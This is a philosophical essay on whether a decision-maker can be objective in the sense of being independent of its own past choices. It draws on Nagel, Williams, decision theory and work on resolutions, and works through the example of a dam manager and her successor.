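# Whether an objective agent is possible, as distinct from an objective model of reality

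## What it would mean for a description, or a decision-maker, to be objective

A description of the world is objective, in the usual sense, when its correctness does not depend on the position, interests or history of whoever holds it. The Moon has the same mass for an astronomer in Chile as for one in Japan, and a chart of a coastline is right or wrong no matter who drew it. People also call a judge or an auditor objective when private attachments do not sway the decision.

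Philosophers dispute whether a decision-maker can be objective in the way a description can. An astronomer can publish a figure for the Moon's mass without changing the Moon. A decision-maker changes the world by choosing, and must then judge the next question from the position its earlier choices have put it in. An *objective agent* would be a decision-maker whose judgements and choices do not depend on its own history, except where that history is evidence or has changed the present situation. The question does not appear under that name in any standard text. The relevant arguments come from moral philosophy, decision theory, the mathematics of ideal reasoners, and experiments on how people treat their own earlier choices.

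### Objectivity as a method

In *The Limits of Objectivity*, the American philosopher Thomas Nagel (1979) treated objectivity as a method of understanding. On his account, beliefs are objective in the primary sense, and truths are objective only in the derived sense that people can understand them by that method. To use the method, a person steps back from their existing view and forms a new one about that view and its place in the world. The old view then counts as an appearance, which the person can confirm or correct from the new one.

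Two people walk into the same room, one from the snow and one from a sauna. The room feels warm to the first and cold to the second. Either can step back and think about how the same air affects skin at different temperatures. This new picture includes both feelings, explains them, and adds an air temperature that is the same for both people. Either person can then step back again to a wider picture.

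According to Nagel, physics developed by repeating this move. People first noticed that things cause perceptions by acting on our bodies. They then noticed that the properties responsible also affect other things and exist when nobody perceives anything, so their real nature need not resemble how they look or feel. Finally, they tried to conceive of that nature without reference to how it appears to any perceiver. The resulting picture keeps structure but leaves out colour, smell and taste, and a rational creature with none of our senses could in principle share it.

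Nagel also thought that stepping back does not always improve understanding, and that anyone who assumes it does will end up with what he called, after Nietzsche, a false objectification. His main example is experience. Even with a very complete theory of a cockroach's sense of taste, we would not know exactly how scrambled eggs taste to the cockroach.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams called the picture this method aims at the *absolute conception* of the world. As he restated it in *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline* (Williams 2000), this conception represents the world "as it is anyway". Its concepts depend as little as possible on ways of perceiving that are peculiar to humans or any other creatures, so that any competent investigators might arrive at it, whatever their senses or culture. His argument for it, which the magazine New Humanist summarises, starts from two people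 who both know something about the world but represent it differently. To explain how both representations can be views of one reality, we need a conception that includes both people and their representations. If we cannot form one, we cannot claim to know the reality that is there anyway.

An analogy with optics helps explain the idea. In Putnam's (1992) version, from *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*, Elmer looks down from a hilltop at Ermintrude, and each looks tiny to the other. A list of the sizes and positions of the bodies in the scene, together with the laws of optics, predicts how each looks to the other, and both can agree on the list.

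Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher, set out the analogy in order to criticise it. He pointed out that nobody can define supply and demand in the language of physics, so it makes no sense to ask a physicist how they are related. He also held that the relation between words and what they refer to involves norms, which a purely scientific account cannot include. Williams replied that he had never expected the absolute conception to include a theory of meaning or to do without concepts. He claimed only that some of our concepts may depend on our perspective much less than others do. Putnam answered that Williams defines the absolute conception through the convergence of inquirers, and that convergence is itself a notion about meaning. Historians and sociologists of science have raised other doubts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* reviews arguments that observation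 depends on theory and that choosing between theories involves value judgements, and it calls the prospects of a science free of all perspective "fairly slim".

The question about agents doesn't depend on how this debate is resolved. It requires only that some descriptions depend far less than others on who holds them, and the example of the Moon's mass is enough to show that they do.

### Objective facts and objective judges

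Aikin points out in *A Pluralist Theory of Objectivity* that "objective" applies both to the things people can be objective about and to the inquirers and judges who are objective about them. An inquirer can be biased and still reach a correct result, or be objective and reach a wrong one. For example, a biased surveyor may get a hill's height right by luck, and a scrupulous one may get it wrong because the instrument is faulty. Theorists who begin with the facts tend to have trouble explaining how anyone can know them, while those who begin with good procedure tend to make its results look like constructions.

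Nagel extended his method from belief to action. A person who steps back from a practical view arrives at a new or enlarged set of values, just as an inquirer arrives at new beliefs. The person keeps some of the original reasons, rejects others as appearances, and adds new ones. For example, someone with a headache who wants an aspirin sees the headache as a reason to have one, and as a reason that an onlooker could recognise. Nagel proposed a test of generality for such reasons, which requires that if something gives one person a reason to act, some general form of that reason applies to anyone else in comparable circumstances. He thought this was a strong condition that might hold for only some kinds of reason.

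Williams allowed, in passages that Putnam quotes, that people might one day converge on an ethical answer. But he denied that the way things are could explain that convergence, though he thought it might explain convergence in science. He also thought the absolute conception would be of little help to people trying to make sense of their own activities, because for that they need concepts that grow out of their practices, culture and history. Nagel and Williams both came to doubt that anyone can decide wholly from a detached standpoint, Nagel in his work on autonomy and Williams in his work on practical deliberation.

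*The Cartesian Anxiety and the View from Nowhere* (Axtell, 2016) quotes a later statement of the aim, in which Nagel wrote of a position "as independent as possible of who we are and where we started". An inquirer starts with a set of senses and some inherited theories, and an agent's starting point also includes everything it has already done.

Objectivity in a decision-maker can mean at least three things. Accuracy about facts means that its beliefs match the world. Impartiality between interests means that it gives no one's welfare extra weight because of whose it is. Independence of its own history means that it would reach the same verdict if different choices had brought it to the same point. An agent can meet any of these demands and fail the others. A lobbyist for a cement company may know every figure about a proposed dam and care only about the company's interests. A mediator may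 weigh the interests of farmers and townspeople equally but rely on a rainfall table that is twenty years out of date. A planner may be accurate and impartial but continue with a scheme because it was her own.

The question of whether an agent can be objective is about whether it can be independent of its own history. This independence has little to do with being nice or even fair, since a wholly selfish agent could have it.

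### The manager and the successor

Suppose a manager in a water ministry approved a dam ten years ago. The dam is now half built and over budget, and the ministry must decide whether to finish it. Just before the decision, the manager leaves and a successor takes over with the same file and the same aims. Should the successor make the same decision the manager should have made?

Two agents can have the same aims, information and options but have made different earlier choices. If they should always decide the same way, then good choices are *history-independent*. If they should sometimes decide differently, then history matters in itself, because nothing else distinguishes them.

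The past can enter the decision in four ways, one of which is as evidence. Ten years of invoices may show that the contractor's estimates run a third too low, which affects how far to trust the latest one. The manager learned this from experience, and the successor learned the same thing by reading. The manager may also remember something that never reached the file, such as an engineer's worried tone in a meeting, but a fuller file would remove that difference in information. Nagel similarly recommended that someone seeking an objective view should treat his own experience as data, as though it had reached him indirectly.

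The past also caused the present situation. A concrete wall stands in the river, two villages have moved, and cancellation would cost the ministry a fee. The manager and the successor face the same situation. The old approval explains how it came about, but gives them no reason beyond those the wall and the fee already provide. The money spent so far matters for what it bought. Apart from that, it is a sunk cost, a payment that no present choice can recover.

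A commitment is different because it can attach to the person who made it. Suppose the manager had personally promised the farmers that the water would come. Many people would think this gives the manager a reason to finish the dam that the successor lacks. If the ministry had made the promise instead, the successor would inherit it with the office, and both would have the same reason to finish the dam.

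Finally, the past can distort judgement. The manager reads the new estimate generously because stopping would mean admitting that the approval was a mistake, a motive the successor doesn't have.

Commitment and distortion threaten history-independence, but evidence and causes do not, because evidence and causes apply equally to the manager and the successor. If personal commitments really do give reasons, then history-independence is a poor ideal, since a good decision-maker would sometimes violate it. Distortion gives nobody a reason, so it doesn't count against the ideal, but it makes it doubtful that a real agent can live up to it.

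One event can act in several of these ways at once. The farmers may have planted orchards because they believed the manager. Those orchards are now part of the situation his successor faces, and the successor also has to consider how breaking the promise would affect the ministry's reputation. The argument about commitment concerns only the bare fact that the manager promised, apart from all such effects.

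### The formal version, and how it becomes empty

Decision theory offers a more exact way to put the condition. A *history* is the full sequence of situations, actions and results up to some moment. A *state* is a summary of the history, and a *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every history the agent might have had. Write s(h) for the state in which a history h ends, and π(h) for the action that the policy assigns to it. The policy is history-independent if

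π(h) = π(h′) whenever s(h) = s(h′).

In other words, the agent makes the same choice after any two histories that end in the same state. Economists who study repeated dealings between players use nearly the same condition. *Markov Perfect Equilibrium* (Maskin and Tirole, 2001) informally defines a Markov strategy as one that depends only on past events that are relevant to payoffs. Course notes from MIT give the condition almost in the form above and add that it essentially eliminates the effect of punishments. A player who follows such a strategy ignores any past insult or favour that left everyone's prospects unchanged.

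An agent loses nothing by ignoring its history when the state has the *Markov property*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines this property to mean that once the agent knows the present state and its own action, earlier history does not improve predictions of the next state and reward. A lemma in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020) shows that the agent can then limit itself to policies that depend only on the current state. If the property fails, policies that use the history may do better. The same paper offers a statistical test for whether the property holds.

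Chess is a familiar case. Against an opponent who never changes style, Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, observes, the position on the board is all a player needs. (Strictly, the position has to include whether the king has already moved, since that decides whether it may castle.)

A state can leave out too much. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a robot that receives only its current camera image. Two identical images may occur at different speeds, and the same action then leads to different results. Requiring the robot to act the same way on identical images would make it clumsy, and nobody would call it more objective for that. Adding recent images or an estimate of speed to the state fixes the problem. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives a medical example. If a patient's risk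 of relapse depends on how long the remission has lasted, then "in remission" is too coarse a state. The model needs a clock that starts when remission begins, which adds information about the past to the state for purely factual reasons.

But the formalism doesn't limit how much a modeller can add to the state. If the state is the whole history, so that s(h) = h, two different histories never end in the same state, so the condition has no cases to compare and every policy satisfies it. A manager who finishes the dam out of pride then counts as history-independent, because the successor has a different past and is therefore in a different state. Hutter notes that the complete history is always a sufficient summary of itself but "not very useful", since an agent could hardly learn how its environment behaves in that form. Nor can the condition distinguish an objective agent if every possible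 agent meets it.

What the state must contain depends on the agent's aims as well as on what helps to predict events. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) deals with agents who care about how widely their total reward might vary as well as about its average, and it considers a larger state that includes the running total of past rewards. A ministry that wanted its total spending on the project to be close to a fixed sum would have a similar reason to look at what it had already spent, even though that money is gone. This is compatible with history-independence, because the successor has the same aim and would look at the same total.

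Preferences shaped by the past are more troublesome. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) studies agents whose attitudes to risk and delay change with experience, and shows that the relevant state may then be the entire history, even when the physical situation has a compact description. The paper also derives the smallest sufficient state. Two histories can be merged if they end in the same physical situation, the agent is indifferent between them under every shared plan for the future, and they remain equivalent after any shared next step. Under further conditions, the remembered part of the state divides into one component relevant to beliefs and another relevant to tastes.

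A modeller can simplify a model by including an agent's preferences in the state, but then a choice that depends only on the state isn't necessarily objective. For example, if the manager of a dam project prefers to finish whatever they began, and the state includes that preference, the manager's choice still depends only on the state.

The condition therefore depends on what counts as part of the state, and the comparison with the successor suggests a rule. A fact belongs in the state if another chooser with the same aims, information and options would face it too, as they would the wall, the cancellation fee, the invoices, the orchards and the ministry's contracts. This leaves out any fact that bears on the choice only because this chooser made the earlier decision. Two histories that differ in who approved the dam can then end in the same state, so the condition again rules some things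 out, including the manager's pride.

The personal promise also fails this rule, which is stricter here than Nagel's account. Nagel calls a reason agent-neutral if its general form makes no essential reference to the person who has it, such as the reason to reduce misery in the world, and agent-relative if it does, such as the reason each of us has to keep our own promises. He counts both as objective because an outsider can understand both. On his account, the manager may well have a reason to finish the dam that the successor lacks but can understand. Anyone in comparable circumstances would have the same reason, but Nagel grants that what counts as comparable depends on the form of the reason, and here it includes having made the promise. An agent who acts on such a reason could therefore be objective in Nagel's sense and still be unable to pass the decision to someone else without changing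 what the right decision is.

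## Arguments that practical decisions cannot be made from a detached standpoint

Nagel and Williams both argued that stepping back from one's own view works less well for deciding than for describing the world. Nagel thought that an agent who steps back far enough no longer sees anything to decide. Williams thought that stepping back from one's desires does not provide an impartial point of view from which to decide. If either is right, the obstacle to an objective agent may lie in the nature of deciding, so even an unbiased agent with excellent information would face it.

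### Nagel's problem of autonomy

Nagel set out his version of the argument in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), and Heysse reconstructs it in *Freedom, Transparency and the Public Sphere* (1998). It begins with the desire to be autonomous, or in control of one's own choices. Someone who acts autonomously has several courses open, and their reasons for the one they take are supposed to fully explain why they took it. But a habit or fear they have never noticed might also have moved them. To rule this out, they would have to review every motive, principle and habit behind the choice. As Nagel put it, we want to determine "not only our choices but the inner conditions of those choices".

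An agent's reasons cannot provide this assurance. Suppose a woman must choose between a secure, prestigious job and a fascinating one with uncertain funding. If she takes the secure job, she can explain her choice by pointing to the security, but she could have explained the other choice equally well by pointing to the work. Because her reasons would make either choice intelligible, they can't explain why she made one and not the other. To find that out, she has to study herself as a biologist or a psychologist would, and ask how her upbringing, temperament and circumstances made security matter more to her.

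From the outside view, however, she finds only events. The two jobs become two ways the world might go, rather than options for her to choose between. Her choice is just another event, and so is her impression that she chose freely. Nagel held that this is so whether or not earlier events determine later ones. An undetermined event in her brain would also be something that merely happens. She needs the outside view to be sure of her autonomy, but she cannot find any autonomy from there.

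Nagel concluded that the desire for autonomy is a desire for something impossible, though he also wrote that he changed his mind about free will every time he thought about it. In a passage that *Thomas Nagel on Free Will* reprints, he extended the puzzle to all action, even a spider's. If the world contains only neural impulses and muscle movements, nobody seems to be *doing* anything, and adding sensations and feelings doesn't change that. He thought the only solution was to treat action as a basic category that we cannot reduce to physical terms or to other mental ones.

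The British philosopher Jennifer Hornsby thinks Nagel's picture leaves agents out from the start. In *Agency and Alienation*, she defines an action as an event of someone's doing something intentionally, so anyone who identifies an action has normally identified an agent too. When a driver slams on the brakes, it makes no sense to treat the slamming as an item in a stream of events and then ask how the driver fits in. Hornsby imagines a woman, Jane, who learns all about the nerve impulses behind an arm movement. Jane can't find anyone raising an arm in the account she is given because it never mentions a person. If Hornsby is right, an objective description of the world can include agents who decide, as long as it describes them as people and not only as collections of nerve cells.

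Heysse objects instead to the demand for a complete explanation. He argues that explanations answer questions, and that the question of whether someone's reasons were really their own arises only in certain cases. He draws on the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who studied how people interpret one another. We make sense of a decision by fitting it to the person's other beliefs and desires, and while it fits we have no cause to look for a hidden influence. Robinson Crusoe, however, goes to sea even though he knows he has every reason to stay at home. Looking back as the narrator, he cannot explain this from his beliefs and desires, so he supposes that some secret decree was driving him. His account shows that people can interpret their own decisions in this way.

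Heysse's reply makes autonomy attainable, but it gives little protection against the kind of distortion that might affect the manager of the half-built dam. Because the manager wants not to have been wrong, she may find reasons for finishing it that fit everything else she believes, and an interpreter would see nothing odd in them. The comparison with her successor is a harder test, because her reasons pass only if someone without her past would also find them sufficient.

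The causes that Nagel's job-seeker looks for are largely her own history, and he makes a good case that nobody can step outside all of them and choose from there. But an objective agent doesn't need to do that to be history-independent. The manager and the successor can reach the same verdict even if neither of them chose their aims or approved what produced them. The manager can step back far enough to notice that pride is affecting how she reads the new estimate, correct for it, and return to the question of the dam. She can't check every influence on her this way, so she can never be completely sure that she has succeeded.

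### Williams on the first person

Immanuel Kant held that reason itself leads people to morality. Williams examined several arguments of this kind in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). One starts from the premise that every agent needs some freedom from interference. It concludes that each agent must lay down a rule against people interfering with one another, and must obey it too. Williams replied that nothing forces anyone to lay down rules. If a legal system has no rule about an act, the act may count as permitted, but where there is no law at all, the absence of a rule neither permits nor forbids anything. He also denied that we can learn what a person should do by asking what they would do if they were a rational agent and nothing more, because nobody could be only that, and actual people have particular powers and desires.

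A deeper argument starts from reflection. A rational agent acts on reasons, so it must be able to stand back from its desires and consider them. When it does this, it sees itself as one agent among others, and its standpoint is then neither that of its own desires nor that of anyone else's. It must therefore be impartial, so it should make rules that harmonise everyone's interests. Kant thought that people exercise the same freedom when they reflect on facts. They can stand back from a perception and treat it as evidence instead of merely being led by it to a belief, just as they can stand back from a desire and treat it as a consideration for or against acting.

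Williams accepted this account of reflection for factual deliberation, where the word "I" adds little. Someone who says "I wonder whether strontium is a metal" is asking about strontium, and the "I wonder" adds only that they are the one having the thought. Sometimes the thinker matters as a source of evidence. If something looks blue to me and I know that my eyesight is unusual, I may conclude that it is green. But asking "What should I think about this?" normally amounts to asking "What is the truth about this?", and so "What should anyone think about this?" Even if I ask what I should think on the evidence I have, I am asking what anyone should think on that evidence. One person's true beliefs must also be consistent with other people's true beliefs, so anyone seeking the truth is already committed to fitting their beliefs together with other people's.

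Practical deliberation, by contrast, is "first-personal, radically so", in Williams's phrase. The action I decide on will be mine, and my desires and deliberation will be among the causes of the change it makes in the world. I can stand back from those desires and think about them, but I am still the person who has them and who will act. If someone else deliberates well about what to do, my conclusion doesn't have to be consistent with theirs. Two people can both be right to conclude that they should try to get the last seat on a train, but they can't both be right if one concludes that the train is full and the other that it isn't.

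Williams also saw a problem with the idea of a self that reflects without being committed to any particular desire. In factual thought, the reflecting self and the unreflecting self both want the truth, which is why people usually give up a belief easily when reflection shows it is mistaken. In practical thought, they have no such shared aim. If I set aside all my desires, it's hard to see why I should care whether any of them, or anyone else's, were satisfied. According to Williams, the Kantian argument goes wrong by equating reflection with detachment.

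He concluded only that rational deliberation does not by itself lead to the impartial standpoint. He allowed that people who already care about justice might usefully ask what rules they would accept if they didn't know their own position. He also accepted that someone who lacks that concern can still reflect on their desires and revise them.

### Past choices or present aims

Williams was arguing about impartiality. Does his argument also show that a decision-maker must depend on its own history?

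Williams's argument shows that a practical verdict depends on more than a factual one. The belief a person should hold depends only on their evidence, while the action they should take also depends on their aims and options. Two people with the same evidence can therefore agree about every fact and still be right to act differently. A person's history helps to produce their evidence, aims and options, but nothing Williams says about the first person implies that history affects what they should do once those three are fixed. History-independence, the view that it has no such further effect, allows verdicts to vary with aims, so it is compatible with the arguments so far.

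Some of what Williams says even supports it. He noted that we can ask what someone else should do by thinking "if I were you", which means reasoning from their interests. The successor can do this for the manager, and if they share the same aims, the answer will apply to both. So although "What should I do?" can't be replaced by "What should anyone do?", it can usually be replaced by "What should anyone do who has these aims and options?" Williams did the same with factual questions when he treated "on the evidence I have" as meaning "on that evidence".

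Bagnoli (2025), in *The Predicament of Temporality*, confirms that Williams had in mind a person's present standpoint. In his later work, he held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead to it from the motives the person has now. Bagnoli presents this as a bias towards the present. She thinks it makes it difficult for Williams to explain how people can exercise authority over their own conduct across time, because a past commitment no longer gives a person a reason to act once it is unconnected with anything they care about.

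History can still affect what an agent should do through aims that contain the word "my". Suppose the manager and the successor both want to keep their own promises, and only the manager has promised the farmers water. If having the same aim means describing it in the same words, then the two share an aim but should act differently, and history-independence fails. If it means wanting the same outcome, then a successor who shares the manager's aim wants the manager's promise to the farmers kept, and both have the same reason to finish the dam. The choice between these readings matters because "I finish what I started" has the same form as "I keep my promises". Williams's argument explains why an agent can have such aims, since the "I" in practical thought refers to a particular person, but it doesn't establish which of these aims a good decision-maker should have.

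### Replies on behalf of impartial reasons

Nagel defended objective reasons for action in his 1979 lectures, several years before Williams's book appeared. He observed that when people deliberate, they normally assume their question has a right answer. They think they might fail to find it, and that it would still be right if they did. To that extent, practical deliberation aims at something independent of the person deliberating.

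Nagel granted that the detached view may be a bad one to live by. He thought our decisions should not conflict with what we could decide, looking on from outside, that a person in our position should do, but that we need not reach them in the same way. A father can go to his daughter's concert because he wants to hear her play, without consulting any principle about fathers, as long as an outsider who did consult one would approve. Nagel did not think logic could establish such principles, but he thought we have to accept some objective values because denying all of them isn't credible. Someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a scratched finger, to use David Hume's example, does not contradict himself but is still unreasonable.

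In Nagel's proposal, how an agent deliberates is separate from the standard its decision has to meet. An agent could deliberate just as Williams describes, in the first person and from its own desires, and still reach only verdicts an outsider would endorse. History-independence is a condition on those verdicts, so it doesn't require anyone to deliberate as though they were nobody in particular. Thomas (2009), in *Internal Reasons and Contractualist Impartiality*, also argues that Williams's account of reasons leaves room for impartial ones, even if every reason must connect with the agent's motives.

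The Kantian reply goes further by denying that deliberation has to work with the motives an agent already has. According to Bagnoli, Kant knew that practical and factual deliberation differ, and he asked agents to organise their conflicting motives under a principle that all rational agents could accept, not to detach themselves from everything they want. Reasoning under that principle produces a new motive, which Kant called respect for the moral law, that can outrank the agent's earlier desires. Bagnoli considers Williams's objection circular because it assumes that reasoning cannot create motives in this way. She also notes that Christine Korsgaard, a leading Kantian, has used Williams's distinction between practical and factual deliberation for her own purposes.

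Bagnoli is the only one of these critics to address the past directly. On her reading of Kant, earlier habits and desires may incline a free agent but do not determine what it does, and anyone who deliberates has to presume that reasoning can do more than confirm old patterns. If that presumption is true, the manager's reasoning can give her a motive to act against her pride as well as help her notice it. But Bagnoli acknowledges that a Kantian theory has to fit what psychologists discover about motivation, and whether reasoning can produce a motive by itself seems at least partly a question for them.

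The Kantian standpoint would not make an agent fully independent of its history in any case. The principle that everyone should keep their promises is general, but like Nagel's agent-relative reasons, it can still give the manager an obligation that the successor doesn't have.

The philosopher Barry Stroud thought that Williams had misdescribed the difference between the two kinds of deliberation. *Practical reasoning, the first person and impartialism about reasons* reports that Stroud instead argued that applying a general conclusion to a particular person can change how well the reasons support it. For example, anyone who sees a child struggling in a lake has good reason to dive in, but if I see the child and cannot swim, that conclusion no longer holds for me.

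The same paper develops this by arguing that practical reasoning is *non-monotonic*, which means that adding a premise can remove the support for a conclusion. In ordinary deductive logic, a valid argument stays valid whatever anyone adds to it. The paper also defends the view, which goes back to Aristotle, that practical reasoning ends in an action, not a belief about what to do. This helps to explain why Williams found the "I" so hard to remove, since other people can share my conclusion that someone should dive in but cannot perform my dive.

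Stroud's diagnosis makes the first person less mysterious. The fact that I can't swim changes the verdict at the lake, and it would do the same for any other non-swimmer. It remains open whether "I approved this dam" is a fact of the same sort. Because practical reasoning is non-monotonic, adding it to the premises could change what the manager should do. But so could adding any other fact, and someone who thinks this one matters has to explain why.

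The most difficult objection to history-independence comes from the British philosopher Peter Winch, who argued that one person's moral judgement need not commit everyone else in the same situation. His example was Herman Melville's story *Billy Budd*, in which Captain Vere must decide whether to hang a sailor who struck and killed an officer who had falsely accused him. Vere condemns the sailor. Winch thought he could not have done so in Vere's place, but he did not conclude that Vere was wrong.

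*Impartial Morality and Practical Deliberation as First‐Personal* (2018) uses Winch's argument to correct the impression that Williams makes practical reasons a matter of mere desire. On this view, a person who deliberates responds to the world as well as to their own desires, and can discover value in the world. But what they discover depends in part on their own deliberating and deciding. Vere's decision, for example, showed what was possible for Vere, and another person might not have found the same thing.

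If two people can deliberate well about the same facts and rightly reach opposite verdicts, perhaps the manager and the successor can too. It depends on what differs between them. If Winch and Vere cared about different things, or gave them different weight, they had different aims, and their disagreement is consistent with history-independence. If they had exactly the same aims, the case suggests that the situation permits either verdict. That would be a problem for the view that every decision has a single right answer, but it gives no special weight to what either man had done before. The case would support an argument about history only if their earlier choices had given them different reasons, and the example doesn't require that.

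Thomas (1997), in *Values, Reasons and Perspectives*, tries to remove the apparent inconsistency in such judgements by adapting the economist Amartya Sen's idea of *evaluator relativity*, that the right evaluation of an act may depend on the evaluator's position. A bystander and the captain can then judge differently without contradicting each other. Anyone else in the captain's position might still have to judge as he does, depending on whether that position includes his past.

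### Deliberating with complete knowledge

The arguments so far concern an agent's desires, but others concern its knowledge. A perfectly objective model of the world would presumably cover every event, including the future actions of whoever holds it. Baker argues in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect* that nobody with such a model could rationally deliberate. On this argument, a perfectly rational agent must be able to deliberate about something, but it cannot deliberate about whether to do something it already knows it will do. An omniscient agent knows, for every possible action, whether it will perform it, so no agent can be both omniscient and perfectly rational.

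Baker argues against a family of theories that explain what people ought to do by reference to an ideal agent. The philosopher Michael Smith, for example, has held that a person has most reason to act in a certain way because an omniscient, perfectly rational version of that person would act that way or advise it. This explanation fails if no such agent is possible.

The simple version of the argument needs two provisos. First, the agent's knowledge of what they will do must come from a source other than their own deliberation, such as a brain scan or an infallible oracle. Someone who has decided to mow the lawn thereby knows that they will mow it, but this knowledge can't make the deliberation pointless, because it came from the deliberation. Second, the agent must be certain. A writer may know from experience that she won't finish a paper without a deadline, and still sensibly consider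 the reasons for finishing it, since this time might be different. Baker argues that neither proviso exempts an omniscient agent. It would know its future actions from every available source, and because it would know it was omniscient, it would have no grounds for doubt.

David Hunt objected that an earlier argument of this kind confuses what will happen with what must happen. If I am going to hand over my wallet, it doesn't follow that I can't refuse, so Hunt questioned why a rational agent should reason as though it did. Baker agrees that we can't simply assume a rational agent would reason this way. He argues separately that an omniscient and perfectly rational agent would have to reason like a fatalist, given some modest requirements on how its intentions fit its beliefs. Erik Carlson raised a different worry, that I might foresee an action and also believe that my deliberation will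 cause it. Baker answers that I would then be deliberating when I already knew the conclusion, and it is unclear how that could be rational.

This is a direct conflict between an objective model and an objective agent, since a model that left nothing out would leave its holder nothing to decide. But a small gap in the model is enough to avoid the conflict. The successor could know everything about the river, the contractor and the ministry, and be uncertain only about what he himself is about to do. The argument also concerns knowledge of the future. An agent could have a complete and accurate record of its earlier choices and still deliberate about the next one, so Baker gives no reason to think that this history must influence its verdict.

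### Observers and agents

The difference between describing and deciding may come simply from the fact that an agent is part of the world it describes. The philosopher of physics Jenann Ismael argues that the future seems open to us because our knowledge interferes with the world it represents. Price, in *The practical arrow*, replies that an observer can be part of the world, describe itself and affect what happens without being an agent.

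Price adapts the angels in Wim Wenders's film *Wings of Desire*, who watch over the people of Berlin. In his version, each angel sits on one person's shoulder and tries to predict what that person will do. The angels have no desires about the material world and never decide that anything should happen in it. Price then supposes that an angel's presence unsettles some Berliners, so that the angels' predictions sometimes undermine themselves. This makes prediction harder, but the angels still only try to fit their beliefs to events. Finally, he imagines a mind related to its own body as an angel is to its Berliner. It gathers information about itself, and its predictions affect what its body does, but it never uses the information to choose what to do. He suggests that severe depression may bring people close to this condition.

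Price thinks such a mind can only enquire, which means trying to make its beliefs fit the world, whereas an agent also makes decisions, which means trying to make the world fit what it wants. He finds this distinction in the work of the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1929 that when we consider an action, we are not trying to discover whether it will happen, because whether it happens is up to us.

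Agents and observers can also draw different conclusions from the same action. Suppose people who grew up in Berlin tend to like a certain kind of doughnut. An angel who sees a woman choose one has some evidence that she grew up there. But it would make no sense for her to choose the doughnut in order to have grown up in Berlin, even if she had forgotten where she was raised. If she chose it for that reason, the usual link between the taste and the childhood would no longer hold. So while she is choosing, she cannot treat her choice as a sign of her past in the way the angel can.

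Here the correct way to treat an event depends on who is considering it, which an objective description was supposed to avoid. But the difference comes from being the one who decides, and the successor would be in the same position once the decision was his. Price's example also shows why it would be a mistake for the manager to finish the dam in order to have made a sound estimate ten years ago. Ministries that complete their projects may tend to be ones that planned them well, so an outsider could take completion as a sign of good planning, but finishing the dam now can't change how good the estimate was.

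### How far conceptual argument can go

Philosophers can show by analysing what deciding is that an agent must have aims and must treat its own action as something to settle, not only to predict. No agent can therefore be objective in quite the way a table of planetary masses is. But an agent can meet both conditions and still decide exactly as its successor would.

To show that an agent's earlier choices should count in themselves, someone would have to defend particular aims that refer to the agent's own past. They would also have to explain why a person who has reason to keep her own promise has no similar reason to finish her own dam. Analysis of the word "I" can't do this, because the word appears in both aims. It also can't show how often real people manage to judge a decision they made as they would judge one they inherited. Researchers can learn that only by comparing people who made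 the earlier choice with people who did not.

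## The argument that an agent is bound by what its past choices have produced

Choices change the people who make them. The manager who approved the dam has since spent ten years defending it, hiring for it and making friends on the site, and those years will affect how she reads the new estimate. This suggests an argument that nobody with a past can be objective about what to do next. The argument has no single author, though many philosophers have defended parts of it.

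1. An autonomous agent's choices change its commitments, attachments and dispositions.
2. The agent judges later questions with the commitments, attachments and dispositions it then has.
3. It cannot set all of these aside and still have anything to judge with.
4. Therefore it has no standpoint independent of its history.

Few people would deny that choices have such effects, and Williams gave a good reason to accept the third premise when he asked why a self without desires should care about anything. But that premise applies only to setting everything aside at once. The manager can question her fondness for the dam while relying on her concern for public money, and question that concern later.

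The conclusion is also ambiguous. It may mean only that an agent's history produced its standpoint, which is true of everyone, including the astronomer who measures the Moon's mass. It conflicts with history-independence only if it means that history still matters once we fix the agent's aims, information and options. The premises don't establish that.

A different worry is that every choice may alter the chooser's aims. History-independence compares agents who share the same aims. If each choice changes them, the manager and her successor may never have the same aims, and the condition will have no cases to compare, as happened when the state included the whole history. So it matters what past choices leave behind, and whether it gives the chooser reasons or merely inclines her toward a choice.

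### Resolutions and promises

Jean-Paul Sartre described a gambler who has resolved never to gamble again. When he next gets the chance, he remembers the resolution, but it is now only a memory, and he sees that "nothing prevents me from gambling". Ferrero (2006), in *Three Ways of Spilling Ink Tomorrow*, points out that this problem affects everyone's resolutions and isn't a sign that the gambler is weak-willed. Even if a resolution could keep its force over time, the person who made it could cancel it by another act of will. Kant also noticed that if someone imposes an obligation on themselves, they can release themselves whenever they like, and it's unclear how they were ever bound.

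The gambler is a problem for the accumulation argument, because his past choice seems to have produced very little. Yet people usually do what they have decided to do. Ferrero imagines a philosopher who decides today to spill ink during tomorrow's lecture, to illustrate a point about intentional action. She could take a pill that will make her arm jerk at the right moment, but then the spilling won't be something she does. She could hire someone to kill her if she fails to spill the ink, but then she will spill it to save her life. Or she could simply decide. Ferrero asks how a mere decision can make a difference the next day if it is neither a mechanism nor a threat.

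Some philosophers answer that the decision creates a new reason. David Velleman argued that giving their later selves reasons to act is the only way people can control their future conduct without turning those selves into passive instruments. Sarah Paul suggested that someone who abandons a decision gets evidence that her decisions don't settle what she will do, which weakens a useful ability.

Ferrero thinks the philosopher doesn't need a reason of this kind. If spilling the ink would still improve the lecture, she can do it for that reason. If it wouldn't, perhaps because she has found a mistake in her plan, the extra reason pushes her to do something she no longer sees any point in. On Ferrero's account, her memory preserves her conclusion that she ought to spill the ink, and she assents to it again the next day, usually just by not questioning it. The decision saves her from deliberating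 twice but doesn't give her another reason to spill the ink.

Nefsky and Tenenbaum, in *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, deny that there was ever a puzzle. In their example, someone decides at breakfast to have an avocado burrito for lunch, and at noon walks to the restaurant and orders one. She is acting on her own intention, and her breakfast self seems to be giving orders to her lunchtime self only if we think of them as different people. They add that on Velleman's or Paul's view she would be eating the burrito partly to protect her powers of planning, when her actual reason is that it's delicious. They conclude that we don't need reasons created by decisions to explain how people act on their plans, though they don't claim to have shown that decisions never create reasons.

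On either account, the manager's earlier approval of the dam gives her no reason to finish it once she asks whether she should. She could rely on that decision until the new estimate reopened the question. Now she has to consider the same things as her successor.

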